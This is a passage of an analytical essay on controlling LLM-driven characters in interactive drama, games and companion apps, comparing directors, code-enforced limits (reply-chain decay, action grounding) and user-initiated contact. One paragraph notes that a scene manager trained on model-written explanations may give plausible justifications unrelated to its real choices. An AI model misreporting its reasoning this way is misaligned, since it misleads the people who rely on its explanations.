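IBSEN's director plans every line, but later systems leave more to the actors. *OPEN-THEATRE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit in which a drama's author divides it into scenes. For each scene, the author writes the place, time and background, what each character wants, and a list of *plotlines*, the events that must happen before the next scene can begin. Nobody needs to write the dialogue. In a detective story set in a station waiting room during a typhoon, a woman named Masako is supposed to hand out towels. If the player asks her why she seems nervous, she can respond to that first and hand out the towels later.

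The director decides even less in *AdaMARP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where it is called a *scene manager*. It can only open the first scene, choose who speaks next, change the scene, introduce a new character or end the story. Each new character comes with a persona and a motivation, but the scene manager never writes anyone's lines. Its powers are roughly those of the world agent in BookWorld's Free Mode, which shows how similar the two sides of this debate have become. An author who wants Brack to hint at the pistol would have to give him a reason to do so and then let him speak at the right moment.

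The scene manager gives a reason for every move, which should help an author who wants to know why the innkeeper has suddenly appeared. However, the researchers created its training examples for choosing speakers by having a language model explain each change of speaker in finished dialogues. A scene manager trained on these explanations learns to give plausible justifications, which may differ from what actually produced the choice. After this training, a model with only 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading general model of 2025, at managing scenes. Directing may therefore be a skill that designers can train separately and run on a small model.

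A designer can also control a plot by removing characters' options instead of giving them instructions. Clerc and colleagues mention a 2019 technique called *story-graph pruning*, which limits what computer-controlled characters can do, based on the long-term consequences, but doesn't limit the player. Suppose a game is supposed to end with the miller on trial. The innkeeper could accuse him in public, go to the magistrate, or burn down the mill with him inside. The software looks ahead along each path, finds that the fire would make a trial impossible, and removes the fire from her options but not the player's.

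A character directed this way never receives an order, so she never has to obey one that makes no sense to her. But an innkeeper with a grudge may start to look strangely restrained if the only thing she never does is act on it. The technique also depends on an explicit map of possible actions and their effects, and a language model can propose actions that aren't on the map. A designer would have to extend the map during play or limit the characters to a fixed list of actions, which is already close to letting them act freely within limits that code enforces.

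### When the player leaves the plot

Directing the cast is of little use if the player ignores the story. SENNA, a 2025 system that runs a text-based fantasy game, addresses this problem. An earlier version of the game accepted almost everything players tried, even when it contradicted the story or skipped its main events. SENNA instead follows a published adventure and divides the work of a *game master*, the person who runs a tabletop role-playing game, among five language-model components.

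The *Scribe* reads the adventure before play begins and turns it into a *narrative graph*. Each point in the graph is a milestone, such as meeting a wolf or reaching some ruins, and each connection has yes-or-no conditions. To get from the wolf to the ruins, the player must have beaten the wolf and found the tracks. When the player types an action, the *Examiner* classifies it as allowed, allowed as an attempt that may fail, or not allowed because it would break the story or its world. If the action can go ahead, the *Navigator* checks whether it has unlocked a milestone. The *Narrator* then tells the player what happens, and the *Archivist* updates the record of people and places.

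Twelve experienced role-players each spent 75 minutes playing an adventure in which they investigated a plague of rats at a brewery. Nearly all the required events took place in every session, while only about half the sessions included optional events. Most of the players felt free enough, and several said that a human game master would have set similar limits. One felt forced to kill a giant spider after looking for another way past it. Average ratings for autonomy, immersion and the appeal of the other characters were lower than for the earlier version, but different people rated that version, so the comparison is only rough.

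The study also tested ways to turn players away from something the story can't accommodate. The developers asked five game masters to rank six methods, then dropped humour and the *illusion of choice*, in which the player meets the same ogre whichever corridor they take. The 12 players then replayed three moments from the adventure with each of the remaining four methods. They rated how appropriate each response was, from −3 to 3, and picked the best one for each moment, for a total of 36 choices.

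| Method | Game masters' average rank (1 is best) | Players' average rating | Times picked as best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing without a reason | 5.0 | −2.03 | 0 |
| Giving the player more information | 1.2 | 1.67 | 8 |
| Having another character object or plead | 2.4 | 1.94 | 10 |
| Showing the consequences | 2.4 | 2.19 | 18 |

Players strongly disliked bare refusals, and one said that being refused made the forbidden action more tempting. Their preference for consequences is harder to interpret. The developers had described this method as letting a disruptive action go ahead and making the player live with the result, but in the scenes that players saw, the game often showed a vision of what would happen and then blocked the action. One player enjoyed doing "the funny stuff" in the vision and noticed that the game still refused it afterwards. The method players liked best was therefore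 often a refusal too, but it took their idea seriously enough to show what would happen.

The players knew tabletop games and had agreed to play a prepared adventure for an afternoon. A player who expects an open world may be much less patient. SENNA also relies on a language model, the Examiner, to decide what the graph permits, so its limits are only as reliable as the Examiner's judgement.

### Directing by preparation

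An author can keep control without a director watching the game by preparing the characters' reactions beforehand. *Grand Theft Auto VI*, which Rockstar Games released in November 2026, does this for the population of an entire fictional state. Its pedestrians are not character agents. 稲川 (2026) reports in *『GTA6』開発に生成AIは「一切関与していない」* that the chief executive of Take-Two, Rockstar's parent company, said generative AI had no part in the game's development.

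Rockstar instead gave the pedestrians in *GTA 6* personality traits. Their responses depend on their temperament, how aggressive they are and how the player treats them, according to GamesRadar+'s *600,000 animations are the appetizer*. Rob Nelson, co-head of Rockstar North, said the team asked itself, "How many are going to test me?" The game has about 600,000 animations for these characters, twice as many as Rockstar's previous game, *Red Dead Redemption 2*, and a new team art-directed every character, according to TechRadar's *Rockstar says 'every room' in GTA 6 has been hand-crafted*. Nearly 1,000 sets of animations cover what the crowds do when nothing much is happening, according to Dean (2026) in *GTA 6's pedestrians are built to the same standard*.

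*Rockstar's Rob Nelson explains how GTAVI became a living world* (Takahashi, 2026) describes a player who is stuck at a red light, drives around the queue, hits another car and flees. The other drivers may swear or angrily chase the player. A driver who gives chase has a goal of sorts, but the player's actions prompted it. The developers mostly describe such reactions. A woman who lies on the beach looking at her phone does so unprompted, so she has a little initiative, but like the watchman on his fixed route, she has hardly any autonomy.

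The game is good evidence that a world can feel alive to players without characters who run their own lives. Takahashi, who had played it for about 85 hours, thought it fulfilled the old promise of a living world, and he admired even more how well its roughly 60-hour written story fitted that world. He also reports that people at Rockstar worried a world could become so realistic that it was as boring as real life, with traffic as the example. Supporters of strong story make much the same complaint about simulated towns.

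But this approach takes a great deal of work. Rockstar spent more than ten years on the game, and few studios could afford to do the same. Preparation also works best for encounters that last a minute or two, and it probably won't cover a player who wants to ask a pedestrian what she thinks of her landlord.

### What direction does to a character

The strongest objection to directors is that they turn characters into puppets. If the innkeeper crosses the room only because the director needs her there for the plot, a player who knows her well may notice. Evidence is mixed on whether direction makes characters less consistent, and the answer depends partly on how many models play the cast.

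Xu and colleagues compared three arrangements in Open-Theatre, using a detective story, a *Harry Potter* adventure and a version of *Romeo and Juliet*. Ten AI players with temperaments from cooperative to aggressive played through the stories, and GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 5. The figures below are for the versions with long-term memory.

| Arrangement | Character consistency | Coordination between characters | Keeping to the plot | Seconds per turn |
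|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model runs the plot and plays everyone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 16.8 |
| A director, with a separate actor for each character | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 40.6 |
| A director, with one actor for all characters | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 25.0 |

The model that did everything kept to the plot best, but its characters were the least consistent. This may be because a model that knows what the scene needs tends to give the needed line to whoever is speaking. Separate actors stayed in character, but they coordinated badly and took more than twice as long. These figures suggest that a director does not ruin characters as long as it does not also play them.

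IBSEN supports the same conclusion. When Han and colleagues removed the director's instructions to the actors, both the plot and the characters became less consistent. The differences were small and came from five plays per version, but they suggest that a good instruction can help an actor stay in character. Neither experiment distinguishes between directions that suit a character and directions the character has reason to refuse, which was the problem the 2002 group had raised.

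A director can make refusal less likely by giving the actor a motive without revealing the plot. *Towards Enhanced Immersion and Agency for LLM-based Interactive Drama* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the director reads the script and sends each actor only a motivation for its next action. The actors never see the script. Suppose an author needs the innkeeper to tell the player about her missing brother. The director could tell her that the player's character has an accent from the town where her brother was last seen, and that she wants to find out more. She then has her own reason to start the conversation, and can explain it if the player asks later.

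The director can also change the plot to suit the player. Every five steps, it reviews what the player seems to want and may alter one upcoming event or add a new one. It is limited to one event because the model otherwise tended to invent events that had little to do with the story. Ten volunteers and ten AI players tried the system with a snowbound-style mystery set in a closed waiting room, and six people with a background in the humanities rated the sessions from 1 to 5. With the director's reviews, the score for the player's influence on the story rose from 3.5 to 4.0, the score for how well characters responded to the player's intentions from 3.3 to 4.0, and the score for the story's progress from 3.9 to 4.3.

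The mystery was the typhoon story in which Masako hands out towels, and it also shows how plot revisions can go wrong. When the player said Masako looked unwell and offered to help, the revised plot had her slip him a note warning of danger. This was a reasonable response to his concern, but the note belonged to the next scene. The model that revises the plot can read the entire script, and it had moved the note forward. Another time, the player asked whether anyone liked tennis, and the revised plot gave the station a tennis court that does not exist in the game.

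Keeping actors ignorant can also hurt the story's progress. Wu and colleagues also tried a hybrid version, in which one model ran the opening scene alone and separate actors took over for the other two scenes. Human raters found the characters slightly more attractive with separate actors throughout (4.2 against 3.9 for the hybrid), but they scored the story's progress lower (3.6 against 4.3), which the researchers attributed to information lost between the director and the actors. The raters also found the characters no more consistent with separate actors throughout (3.9 against 4.1), which is a reason not to rely too heavily on GPT-4o's verdict about Open-Theatre.

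When nothing in the world supports a direction, it is better to change the character's circumstances than just to add a motive to her prompt. If the innkeeper has to be at the mill by midnight, the stable boy could come in and say that the miller is loading his cart and means to leave before dawn. The player hears the news too, understands why she reaches for her coat, and may decide to go with her. If the director instead told her that she suddenly longs to confront the miller, a player who has just spent a quiet evening with her would find this odd.

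This kind of direction can fail. The innkeeper might send the stable boy back to delay the cart, or decide that she is glad to see the miller go. An author who can accept that may let her choose and have the miller's departure lead to a different scene. If the rest of the plot depends on the meeting, the director needs a backup event, such as a broken axle that brings the miller to the inn.

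## The case for free behaviour within limits set by the program

A director needs a plot to steer towards, and many games have none. When five players each bring a character into a shared online room, nobody has written an ending, and the players may all want different ones. Leaving the characters entirely to themselves doesn't work well either, because a character that answers everything or won't drop a grievance can take over the room. The middle view is that characters should decide what they want and what to say about it, while ordinary code sets how often they may act, how long they may keep answering each other, which actions exist, and who can interrupt.

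A program can enforce such limits without understanding the story. IBSEN's director had to judge whether a scene had met its objective, and people sometimes disagreed with its decisions. A rule that counts replies requires no such judgement, so a designer can work out much of its effect in advance. The drawback is that the rule counts every reply equally, whether it is a confession or a remark about the weather.

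### What went wrong without limits

Guo and colleagues, who wrote *Bounded Autonomy* (April 2026), work for Kotoko AI, which makes the multiplayer game the paper describes. When they gave the game's characters broad freedom during development and early release, the same kinds of failure recurred. Characters fixated on narrow premises, committed fully to behaviour that made sense in the moment but disrupted the room, and proposed actions that were socially inappropriate or that the game couldn't carry out. The failures also spread, because the characters reacted to one another. Players ended up either managing every move or handing control to characters whose behaviour no longer felt like part of a game.

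The developers give no counts, so their account explains why they wanted limits better than it shows how badly characters need them.

Every character in the game belongs to an online player and leaves when that player disconnects. The game is probably *Bside*, since Kotoko's London company is Biibit Ltd and the characters in *Bside* are Biibits. Players design a Biibit's looks and personality and then watch it make friends. Its developers tell players on Steam that the game "is not about control". This is consistent with a paper on controlling characters, because limits in the program are meant to save players from constantly controlling their characters.

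With a 40-second heartbeat for each character, someone in a room of five gets a chance to act about every eight seconds, not counting responses. Player input and other characters' actions also trigger the model, without waiting for the heartbeat. Player input comes first and responses second, so characters act on their own initiative when nobody wants anything from them. Guo and colleagues concede that a 40-second interval makes characters slow to notice fast-moving events, but accept this because a shorter one would mean more calls to the model and higher costs.

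If several characters address the same character at once, the program has her answer the one she has the strongest relationship with, and it breaks ties at random. While she is talking, it rejects any new action for her unless a player requested it. It also suppresses lines that nearly repeat something she said recently.

The relationship rule keeps conversations from scattering, but it could exclude newcomers, because the program will choose an old friend over someone who has just joined the room whenever both speak at once. Guo and colleagues don't claim it is the best possible rule. In their follow-up tests, all the characters had the same relationship score, so the program never had to choose between a friend and a stranger.

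### When a conversation ends

If characters can respond to each other, every response is a new event that others can respond to, so a single greeting can keep a room of characters talking indefinitely. People end their conversations, and Guo and colleagues cite research on online discussions showing that the longer a thread is, the less likely it is to get another reply. They built the same tendency into their program so that ending a conversation would not depend on the model.

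The program gives each event a number, its depth in the chain. Player input has depth 0, as does an event that the developers inject. An action that a character starts herself has depth 1, a reply to it has depth 2, a reply to that has depth 3, and so on. The chance that an event at depth s gets a reply is

P(s) = max(0, 1 − 0.2(s − 1))

The first reply is therefore certain, and the chance of a reply drops by 0.2 at each step until it reaches zero at depth 6. If the innkeeper finds the miller in the same room and accuses him, the chance that their quarrel reaches a given depth is the product of the reply chances at all earlier depths.

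| Depth | What happens | Chance of reaching this depth | Chance of a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She accuses him of cheating her | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | He denies it | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | She puts his crooked scales on the table | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | He blames his apprentice | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| 5 | She threatens to go to the magistrate | 0.192 | 0.2 |
| 6 | He offers to pay her back | 0.038 | 0 |

Her threat, for instance, comes after three uncertain replies, so its chance is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.192. The average length of a chain is the sum of the chances of reaching each depth, about 3.5. One quarrel in five ends with the miller's denial, and about one in 26 reaches his offer to pay.

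A quarrel that stops early can start again. The innkeeper may begin a new chain by bringing up the flour again at her next heartbeat, or her player can tell her to press the point sooner. Still, two times in five the miller will stand silent in front of his crooked scales for reasons unrelated to him, and if he looks guilty, it will be by accident.

To test the rule, Guo and colleagues put five characters in a party room and had one of them start a debate with another. They ran this 20 times with the rule and 20 times without it, stopping any chain that reached depth 10. All 20 chains without the rule reached that cap, while all 20 with it ended by themselves at depths between 2 and 6. In 100 more trials, some with other pairs of characters and some with a friendlier opening, every chain without the rule again reached the cap and every chain with it ended by itself.

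With the rule, chains reached an average depth of 4.4 in the first test, compared with the 3.5 that the formula gives for a single chain. The averages in the later trials, from 3.9 to 4.5, were also higher than 3.5. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large in 20 trials, and Guo and colleagues don't explain it. A designer who uses the formula in a new game should therefore measure how long the chains get rather than rely on it.

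The share of events that characters started themselves rose from 61.5% without the rule to 77.3% with it. Guo and colleagues conclude that shorter chains restore space for spontaneous behaviour. But the share can also rise simply because there are fewer replies. For example, 16 self-started actions and 10 replies give a share of 61.5%. If half the replies disappear, the same 16 actions make up 76%. The result shows that replies took up less of the room's activity, but it doesn't show that characters acted on their own ideas more often.

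The test also compared the rule only with having no stopping rule. The developers did not try a fixed limit of four replies, which would also have ended every chain, or an instruction telling the model to let a conversation drop, which might have. The advantage of chance is probably variety, since players would soon notice if every argument stopped after the fourth reply.

### From an intention to an action

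During the conversation, the program also restricts what the characters can do. The game can execute 378 actions, each combining an animation with elements such as dialogue, movement and relationship changes. Of these, 258 are things to say to someone, such as praise or a challenge. Another 90 are gestures towards someone, and 30 are things a character does alone, such as reading a book.

When a character turns to someone else, the model names one thing to say and one gesture. When she acts alone, it describes her intention in ordinary words. A second, much smaller model matches either result to an available action by scoring how close the words are in meaning to each action's name, much as Smallville's memory system scores relevance. If the best match scores below 0.3, the program uses the safe default. For example, a request to teleport to another dimension came closest to "Jump", but scored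 only 0.248.

The program removes actions that contradict the character's current emotion before it looks for a match, so a happy character can't do anything sad or angry. With this simple form of gating, the model doesn't need to track which actions suit which mood. But the filter is crude, because people sometimes laugh at funerals. A cheerful innkeeper who has just learned what the miller did should be able to turn furious at once, but she can't until her emotion label changes. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the filter doesn't account for mixed feelings or rapid changes of emotion.

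The developers tested grounding with 100 requests they had written, ranging from close paraphrases of listed actions to things no character could do. One person judged whether each match was a reasonable way to carry out the request.

| Kind of action | Actions available | Requests | Best match reasonable | Reasonable match in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking to someone | 258 | 45 | 87% | 96% |
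| Acting alone | 30 | 25 | 84% | 84% |
| Gesture towards someone | 90 | 30 | 63% | 77% |

Many of the errors in speech were near misses, such as matching a request to comfort a sad friend with an action for expressing sadness. But the judge may have been lenient, because the published examples include "Express disagreement/disapproval" as a reasonable match for a request to express agreement.

All four errors in solitary actions came from requests to do something impossible, such as fly or breathe fire. The safe default is supposed to handle these requests, but only the request to teleport scored low enough to trigger it. The program accepted an unsuitable action for the other three.

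Gestures caused the most trouble. A request to take a photo with someone matched an action for photographing that person naked. A warm smile matched an intimate gesture, and a gentle pat on the shoulder matched touching the other character's neck. A higher threshold would hardly help, because the photo match scored 0.636, while a good match for reading a book quietly scored 0.634. The scores measure how similar two descriptions are, and descriptions can be very similar even when one of the actions would be seriously offensive.

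Guo and colleagues tried to fix this by removing the 20 most explicit actions, but when they repeated the 30 requests for gestures, accuracy fell from 63% to 53%. Some of the removed actions involved grabbing someone's body, and these had been the closest matches on the list for pushing a person away or catching someone by the arm. Without them, the program chose milder intimate gestures that fitted even less well. The list contains many kinds of bodily contact at every level of explicitness, and the matching model often confuses them.

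The fall is three requests out of 30, too few to show that removing explicit actions makes matching worse in general, but it suggests that removal won't make matching more accurate. A designer may still have good reason to remove them, because this test counts all bad matches equally, and a player who wanted a photo will mind an awkward gesture far less than a naked picture. If a character must never do something, the surest way to prevent it is to leave the action off the list. The designer then has to add suitable actions, such as an ordinary shove, for the requests that the removed action used to serve.

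Guo and colleagues point out that a bad gesture does less damage than a bad line, because gestures only accompany speech and the game can leave them out. They suggest sorting gestures into broad families and then matching within a family. A more capable actor model probably wouldn't solve the problem on its own, because the smaller model does the matching.

Accuracy in the live game could be higher or lower than in this test. The developers wrote the requests with the list of actions in mind, and they warn that this may have inflated the results. But the actor model chooses speech and gestures from the list by name, and a name should be easier to match than a loose description.

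### Whispering to a character

Players can steer a character by typing what Guo and colleagues call a *whisper*, a short phrase about what the character should do next. The program treats it as player input, so it can interrupt a character who is already talking. If the whisper concerns another character, the model uses it to choose the speech action and the gesture and to write the line. In one test, the whisper was to compliment someone's achievement. The model came up with a specific achievement, and the character smiled and said, "That pitch you closed last week? Brilliant."

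The developers tested 30 whispers they had written themselves, and one person judged the results. The character's behaviour went in the intended direction in 26 cases, fully in 21 and partly in five. These 26 included all 20 whispers about another character. The partial successes included lines or gestures that missed the point and one response that was too mild.

All four failures came from the ten whispers that asked a character to do something alone. These whispers bypass the actor model, so none of the failures came from a character insisting on her own way. The program compares the player's words directly with the 30 solitary actions, and if none of them fits, the character has no other way to convey what the player meant. By contrast, a character who makes the wrong gesture while giving a compliment can still express the compliment in words.

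To check whether the characters would have done the same things without a whisper, Guo and colleagues took five of the cases, left the situation unchanged and replaced the whisper with an opposite one, such as open disagreement instead of a compliment. The characters followed the new whisper every time.

This is reassuring for a player who wants to influence a character, but the character then has only some freedom in how she acts and very little in what she is trying to do. She will praise a colleague or argue with him depending on what her player has just typed. That may be what people want from a character that represents them. It would suit the innkeeper less well, since a passing traveller could end her years-long quarrel with the miller by whispering to her to forgive him. A designer could let her refuse whispers that conflict with a strong motive, but players would then have less control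 and would probably want to know why she had refused.

### Teammates that follow commands

Guo and colleagues contrast whisper with systems in which players give characters direct orders. Their example is *F.A.C.U.L.* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which presents an AI teammate for the shooting game *Arena Breakout: Infinite*. A player can tell the teammate aloud to clear the second floor or take cover behind a certain tree. A small, fast model splits the order into actions and targets, and a larger model handles anything the small one interprets with low confidence. Other software finds the tree the player means. The order is then carried out by a *behaviour tree*, a branching set of conditions and actions that programmers write by hand.

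In 100 sessions, players gave 2,550 commands, and the complete system chose the right action and target for 87% of them, in about 0.6 seconds each. This result isn't comparable to Kotoko's 87% for speech, because these were real commands from people in the middle of a game.

Wei and colleagues also trained the small model to be less confident about commands outside its categories. With this training, it passed 402 of the 2,550 commands to the larger model, up from 229 without it, and accuracy at interpreting commands rose from 83% to 89%. A similar method might help Kotoko's program detect that nothing on its list resembles breathing fire.

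Wei and colleagues asked 24 regular players to compare the AI teammate with a random human partner, a wheel of preset commands and playing alone. They enjoyed the AI teammate and the human partner most, and the command wheel came last in most respects. All of them had played with the AI teammate before, so they may have liked it more than newcomers would. Even so, it makes sense that players prefer obedience in a gunfight, where someone who tells a teammate to retreat to the river wants her to follow the order as given.

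PUBG Ally also follows orders, but it does far more without being told. The South Korean company KRAFTON offered this teammate, named Ella, in a two-week trial in June 2026 for its shooting game *PUBG: BATTLEGROUNDS*. Players talk to her through a microphone. According to the chip company NVIDIA, which developed her with KRAFTON, she loots, fights and finds her way "without requiring continuous prompting".

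Even so, she has little autonomy, because almost everything she does serves the player's aims. Two of her developers told NVIDIA that after one tester asked her to look out for a particular rifle, she started finding it without being asked from the next match on. This counts as initiative because nobody had just prompted her, but the goal came from the player. A character in Kotoko's game may do much less in an hour and still have more autonomy if she spends that hour talking to a friend her player doesn't care for.

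Ella's limits come partly from dividing the work between a behaviour tree and a language model. The behaviour tree handles movement, aiming and immediate reactions in combat, which happen too fast for a language model. The language model runs when the player speaks or something happens in the match. It interprets what the player wants, coordinates with them and produces speech. It is supposed to look up the current values in the game before it refers to her ammunition or health.

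The developers also limited her to one map and one mode, and fixed which items she can use, which she can only recognise and which don't exist for her. PUBG's *Patch Notes* (2026) add that she always lands with the player and leaves the match when the player dies. She can therefore argue with the player about where to land, but she can't land somewhere else.

KRAFTON limits her speech mainly through training. She is supposed to stay neutral on politics and refuse to help with real-world violence, while treating talk of shooting people as part of the game. KRAFTON also uses real-time safeguards, but its *Safe and Responsible AI, Ally* (2026) warns that she may "occasionally respond in ways that fall outside our intended guidelines". Where she lands needs no such warning because ordinary code controls it.

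Her skill needs a limit too. The head of KRAFTON's research on AI for games said that players dislike bots that are too good, and that the aim was a humanlike partner people would want to team up with, as 곽 (2026) reports in *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"*. Opinions differ on whether she also needs a limit on how much she talks. TechRadar's *Forget NPCs, now we have CPCs* (2026) notes complaints that she was too chatty and that her talk might drown out sounds that reveal an enemy's position. Judging from a demonstration video, the article describes her as painfully artificial. But KRAFTON's chief executive told investors that players had responded well and that an upgraded version was in development, according to 문 (2026) in *크래프톤 "펍지 엘라이, 긍정적 반응 얻어…업그레이드 버전 개발 중"*.

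The most useful lesson from Ella's development is that measures of a character's behaviour can fail to match players' preferences. KRAFTON recruited more than 1,000 players for about 40,000 matches with early versions of her. According to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*, the company first rated the versions with a formula that combined measures of her speech and actions, but testers ranked them quite differently. KRAFTON then kept adjusting the weights in the formula to reflect what players cared about. Kotoko's results cover how long chains last, how often actions match and how often a whisper works, which are all the kind of measure that KRAFTON found unreliable. They show that the limits do what the developers intended, but players may value something else.

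### What players want from the limits

Guo and colleagues interviewed only two players, for about 45 minutes each, to inform the design. The interviews didn't test any of the limits. Both players had used the system for several months, but they wanted rather different things from their characters. One saw the character as a projection of themselves into the game, and found it "inauthentic" when it said things they wouldn't have said. Seemingly random remarks from other people's characters also confused this player. The other called the character "my child", wanted its personality to stay the same, and liked having a companion that didn't demand daily tasks or payments.

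A character that represents its player should perhaps do very little without a whisper, since any line it comes up with itself risks being wrong. A character that is more like a child can be allowed to surprise its owner, as long as it stays in character. The same heartbeat and reply rule would probably feel too loose to the first character's player and about right to the second's. A designer could let players choose how often the heartbeat fires, which would be much easier than finding one interval that suits everyone.

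Two people are too few to show how common either wish is. Guo and colleagues also didn't compare whisper with direct commands or with just watching, so nobody knows whether players of this game would prefer more control or less. A fair test would give each of the three to a similar group of players for several weeks, then compare how many kept playing and how often they felt they had to step in.

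Supporters of strong story would rightly object that limits can prevent bad behaviour but can't make anything interesting happen. Nothing in Kotoko's design works towards a climax. The design could still accommodate a director, who could introduce an event into the room, such as the arrival of a rival, and let the usual rules determine who responds and for how long. The characters would need no secret orders, and the director couldn't make them do anything that isn't on the list.

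Someone who wants characters to pursue their own goals has a different complaint, that the limits suit characters with little to pursue. This may apply to *Bside*, whose developers say on Steam that Biibits mostly chat for now and will be able to pursue life goals later. An innkeeper in such a game could accuse the miller whenever both their players were online, and her player could whisper to her to drop it. But she couldn't brood over the flour all night and set out for the mill at dawn, because she stops running when her player logs off.

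## The case for leaving the initiative with the user

A companion character can message its user after she logs off, even while she is in a meeting or asleep. She then has to read the message and decide whether to answer. The character has nothing else to do, so a badly timed message inconveniences only the user. People who would leave the initiative with the user think a character should wait until she speaks to it, unless she has agreed to hear from it or it has a reason to write that she would accept.

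The case for leaving the initiative with the user is strongest for companions that send notifications, because a message at midnight interrupts someone who wasn't using the companion. In a game, an innkeeper who crosses the room to talk takes up a few seconds of time the player has already set aside for playing.

### When an interruption is worth it

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed a precise test for when software should act without a request. Its example was LookOut, a program that analysed each email as the user opened it and estimated how likely she was to want to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment.

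Under Horvitz's rule, a program should act only when acting has a higher expected value for the user than waiting. There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the service or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. The designer gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a companion could remind its user about a dental appointment, and the outcomes have the following invented values.

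| | She needs the reminder | She doesn't need it |
|---|---|---|
| The companion sends it | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| The companion waits | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If p is the probability that she needs the reminder, then

value of sending = 1.0p + 0.5(1 − p)

value of waiting = 0.2p + 0.9(1 − p)

At p = 0.4, sending is worth 0.70 and waiting 0.62, so the companion should send the reminder. The two are equal at a threshold that depends on only two differences. A needless reminder costs her 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and a needed one benefits her by 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The threshold is the cost divided by the sum of the cost and the benefit:

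p* = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 1/3

The companion should send the reminder only if p is above a third. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If she is deep in her work, the value of a needless reminder might fall from 0.5 to 0.1. That doubles the resulting loss to 0.8 and raises the threshold to a half, so the companion should now wait at p = 0.4.

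LookOut could also ask a question when it was unsure, since a needless question usually bothers people less than a needless action. A companion can seldom do this, because asking a user whether she wants a reminder about her dentist appointment already reminds her of it.

Horvitz also tried to make poor guesses less disruptive for the user. In one mode, an animated figure asked aloud whether she wanted an appointment. If she said "not now" or "go away", it nodded and disappeared, and if she didn't answer, it made an apologetic gesture and left. Users could also set the thresholds.

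### Why "thinking of you" is harder to justify

The rule suits reminders because the companion can be right or wrong about whether the user needs one, and can learn from the result. LookOut, for example, counted an email as relevant if the user opened her calendar soon after reading it, and used such cases to improve its estimates.

A "thinking of you" message usually serves no goal the user already had. Its value depends on how it makes her feel, and her behaviour afterwards is poor evidence of that. She may reply because she is pleased or because she would feel rude if she didn't, and a program that counts every reply as a success will learn to send more messages either way.

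Turning the message down may also be harder for her. Feng and colleagues observe that a user can dismiss an unwanted reminder as unhelpful, but a "thinking of you" message isn't presented as helpful, so declining it may feel like rebuffing the companion. If so, an unwanted message does more harm, which in Horvitz's terms raises the threshold for sending one.

The rule still allows some such messages. If a user has told her companion that Sunday evenings are lonely and that she would like to hear from it then, it has good evidence that she will welcome a message. Agreement in advance matters so much on this view because her request is much better evidence than anything a model infers from her silence.

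### Four companions and four assistants

Besides interviewing users, Feng and colleagues inspected twelve open-source code bases to see how existing programs decide when to contact someone. They mainly compared four companions with four assistants that use much the same mechanisms. The other four code bases were Letta Code, which serves both purposes, and three components that developers add to other systems. The researchers read the code and prompts without running them, so the study shows how developers set up these programs, but the programs may behave differently in use.

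| System | What can lead to contact | What can hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Miru (companion) | A long silence or an unanswered message | Code checks whether the user has recently been active |
| N.E.K.O (companion) | Among other things, an invitation to play a mini-game | Code pauses contact after the user says goodbye |
| pulse (companion) | A heartbeat, if the model then chooses to make contact | A quiet mode that follows the clock or that the user turns on |
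| Psycheros (companion) | A schedule, inactivity, a changed file or a signal from other software | Code enforces minimum gaps between actions |
| Sentient (assistant) | A suggestion that a model judges worth sending | Code holds notifications during quiet hours |
| Leon (assistant) | Something in its memory that seems to need attention | Code skips recent conversations and enforces gaps |
| GAIA (assistant) | A reminder the user asked for, or a task it is tracking | Code checks the task's status |
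| OpenClaw (assistant) | A recurring job that works through a checklist | Code requires idle time and skips an empty checklist |

The assistants generally need a useful reason to write. GAIA, for example, doesn't act on an intention the user merely mentioned. The companions can write without a task, and Miru treats the user's silence as a reason to write. Horvitz's rule would suggest almost the opposite, since someone who hasn't answered the last message has given some evidence that she doesn't want another.

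One of the components, dylan-heartbeat, goes further by prompting the model after a set period of silence. The model has to produce a specific marker to stay quiet. The program sends nearly anything else the model writes to the user's phone, so if the model omits the marker, the user gets a message that nobody decided to send.

#### What a companion records while its user is away

The systems also differ in what they do when the user doesn't open the app for an afternoon. Sentient may merge duplicate records about her and resolve contradictions between them. Pulse saves a short note about the interval, even if the model chooses to rest at a heartbeat, and includes it in later prompts so the companion can tell her afterwards what it did that afternoon. Psycheros has an optional mode, off by default, that prompts the model for first-person notes on the "texture" of passing time.

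Miru treats the user's absence as emotionally meaningful. Its prompt suggests that silence may be a sign of restraint and a long absence a sign of coldness, and the program changes its estimates of both her mood and the companion's as the gap grows. If she has been on a long flight, she may come back to a companion whose prompt describes her as cold. By contrast, pulse gives the model the time since her last message only so that it won't answer an old message as though the conversation had just paused.

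Dylan-heartbeat lets the model keep a diary, including entries about times it decided not to message the user. The researchers found no code that feeds the diary back to the model, so it can't affect later conversations, even if a user who reads it finds it touching.

#### What happens after a refusal

Some programs make a character hold back after the user turns down a proposal. In N.E.K.O, if the user declines a mini-game, the code waits longer before the next invitation. This rule is simple and predictable, but it covers only mini-game invitations. In Leon, a model judges whether the user's answer was a refusal, and if it was, the program makes similar suggestions less often. This response lasts longer, but it depends on whether the model counts an answer such as "maybe later" as a refusal.

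GAIA's prompt includes an instruction not to repeat offers the user has declined, but no code enforces it. Miru writes the user's responses to earlier messages into its record of the relationship, and the researchers found no code that shows the user this record. A note that the user disliked being disturbed could lead the model to leave them alone, or to treat the refusal as a problem in the relationship that it should try to repair.

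A user can't tell these systems apart by talking to them, because any of them could politely accept "not tonight" and then block the next message, delay it or just add a remark to a file about her. Feng and colleagues recommend storing refusals as fixed rules and sending nothing unless the model's output clearly calls for a message. Their sample was small and contained only open-source projects, so commercial companions may do better or worse.

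### Experiments on unprompted help

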